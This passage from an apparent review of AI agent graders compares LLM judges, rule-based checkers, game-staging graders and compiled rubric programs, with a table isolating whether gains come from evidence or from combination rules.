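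Sun and colleagues tested this on 36 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, each with five attempts, of which some had succeeded and others had failed. The system ranked a successful attempt first or tied for first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for *LLM-as-a-Verifier* using the same model. Counting ties this way favours a grader with a few coarse verdicts over one with finely graded scores. The test measures how well the system picks the best of several attempts, so it doesn't show how often incomplete attempts would pass.

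Fixed checks are most useful for faults that someone can define exactly. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), each of 24 dossiers on computer-network tasks contained one planted defect, such as an outdated snapshot. Two model graders accepted all 24, while a rule-based checker rejected them all and accepted the six clean dossiers. However, the checker could recognise only the four kinds of defect that the experimenters had planted.

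Sometimes a grader has to create a situation to get the evidence it needs. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluates characters in a life-simulation game using 32 criteria, such as whether a character deals sensibly with a broken promise. A recording in which nobody breaks a promise provides no evidence on that criterion. The grader therefore joins the game as a family member and creates the situation itself. For instance, it asks another character for a coffee and checks whether the character actually brings it, because agreeing to fetch it isn't enough.

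Their policy fails a criterion on one material failure, even if the character behaved well on other occasions. The veto therefore applies across occasions, rather than across requirements as in VeriCUA. The grader reached a verdict on 92% of criteria, compared with 56% and 54% for two graders that only studied recordings. Even with staged situations and a strict policy, it identified only 60% of the failures that people had labelled.

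### Does the improvement come from the evidence or the rule?

Most of these graders gather more evidence and also combine it differently, so a better overall result doesn't show which change helped. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) is entirely about fixed rules for combining verdicts. A model translates the rubric into a small program before any answer is available. A model then judges the answer on each criterion, and the program combines the judgments with averages, caps and vetoes. A safety failure can therefore cap the score however good the rest of the answer is. Software checks that the program is well formed, but not that it represents the rubric correctly.

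The following comparisons each hold one side roughly constant.

| Study | Kept the same | Changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriCUA*, AndroidWorld | Rule for the verdict | Added stored data to screen evidence | Successes passed rose from 58% to 88%; false passes stayed at 3 of 41 |
| Sanayei and colleagues | Verdict procedure | Removed access to the trajectory | F1 fell by 0.15 |
| Sanayei and colleagues | Access to evidence | Stopped checking claims | F1 fell by 0.03 |
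| Ryu and colleagues | Scoring policy | Staged situations instead of reading recordings | Agreement with people rose from 0.33 and 0.40 to 0.70 |
| Hong and colleagues | Checklist and calibration | Removed quoted evidence | Weighted kappa fell by 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Chen and colleagues | Judgments on each criterion | Replaced a weighted average with the compiled program | Exact agreement rose by 0.4 to 5.8 points |

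In the game study, a strict policy achieved little without evidence. All three graders followed the same policy, but the one that read recordings in a single call identified only 8% of the failures. It often answered that the evidence was insufficient, which counted as a miss.

Access to files and databases let VeriCUA confirm many more successes, but it wrongly passed three failures both with and without that access. A grader that must confirm every requirement already withholds a pass when evidence is missing, so extra evidence mainly turns abstentions into passes. With so few false passes, however, a moderate effect on the false positive rate could easily have gone unnoticed. For RULERS, the reported uncertainty is large enough that chance could explain each of the four drops.

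Only Chen and colleagues cleanly isolate the effect of the rule, because they reuse the same judgments on each criterion. Their result gives fixed rules only modest support. The compiled program matched the reference score more often on all four datasets, but the weighted average was more often within one point of that score on two of them. The program also differs from the average in how it converts its result to the final scale, so the gain can't be credited to vetoes. And the task was to score written answers from 1 to 5, not to decide whether an agent had finished its work.

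For agents, the nearest evidence again comes from *VeriCUA*, which stores its findings so that its developers can apply different confirmation thresholds without inspecting the phone again. They used the stored findings to compare evidence rules on one set of AndroidWorld runs. VeriCUA passed a smaller share of the successful runs when tasks had more hard requirements, as expected from the arithmetic.
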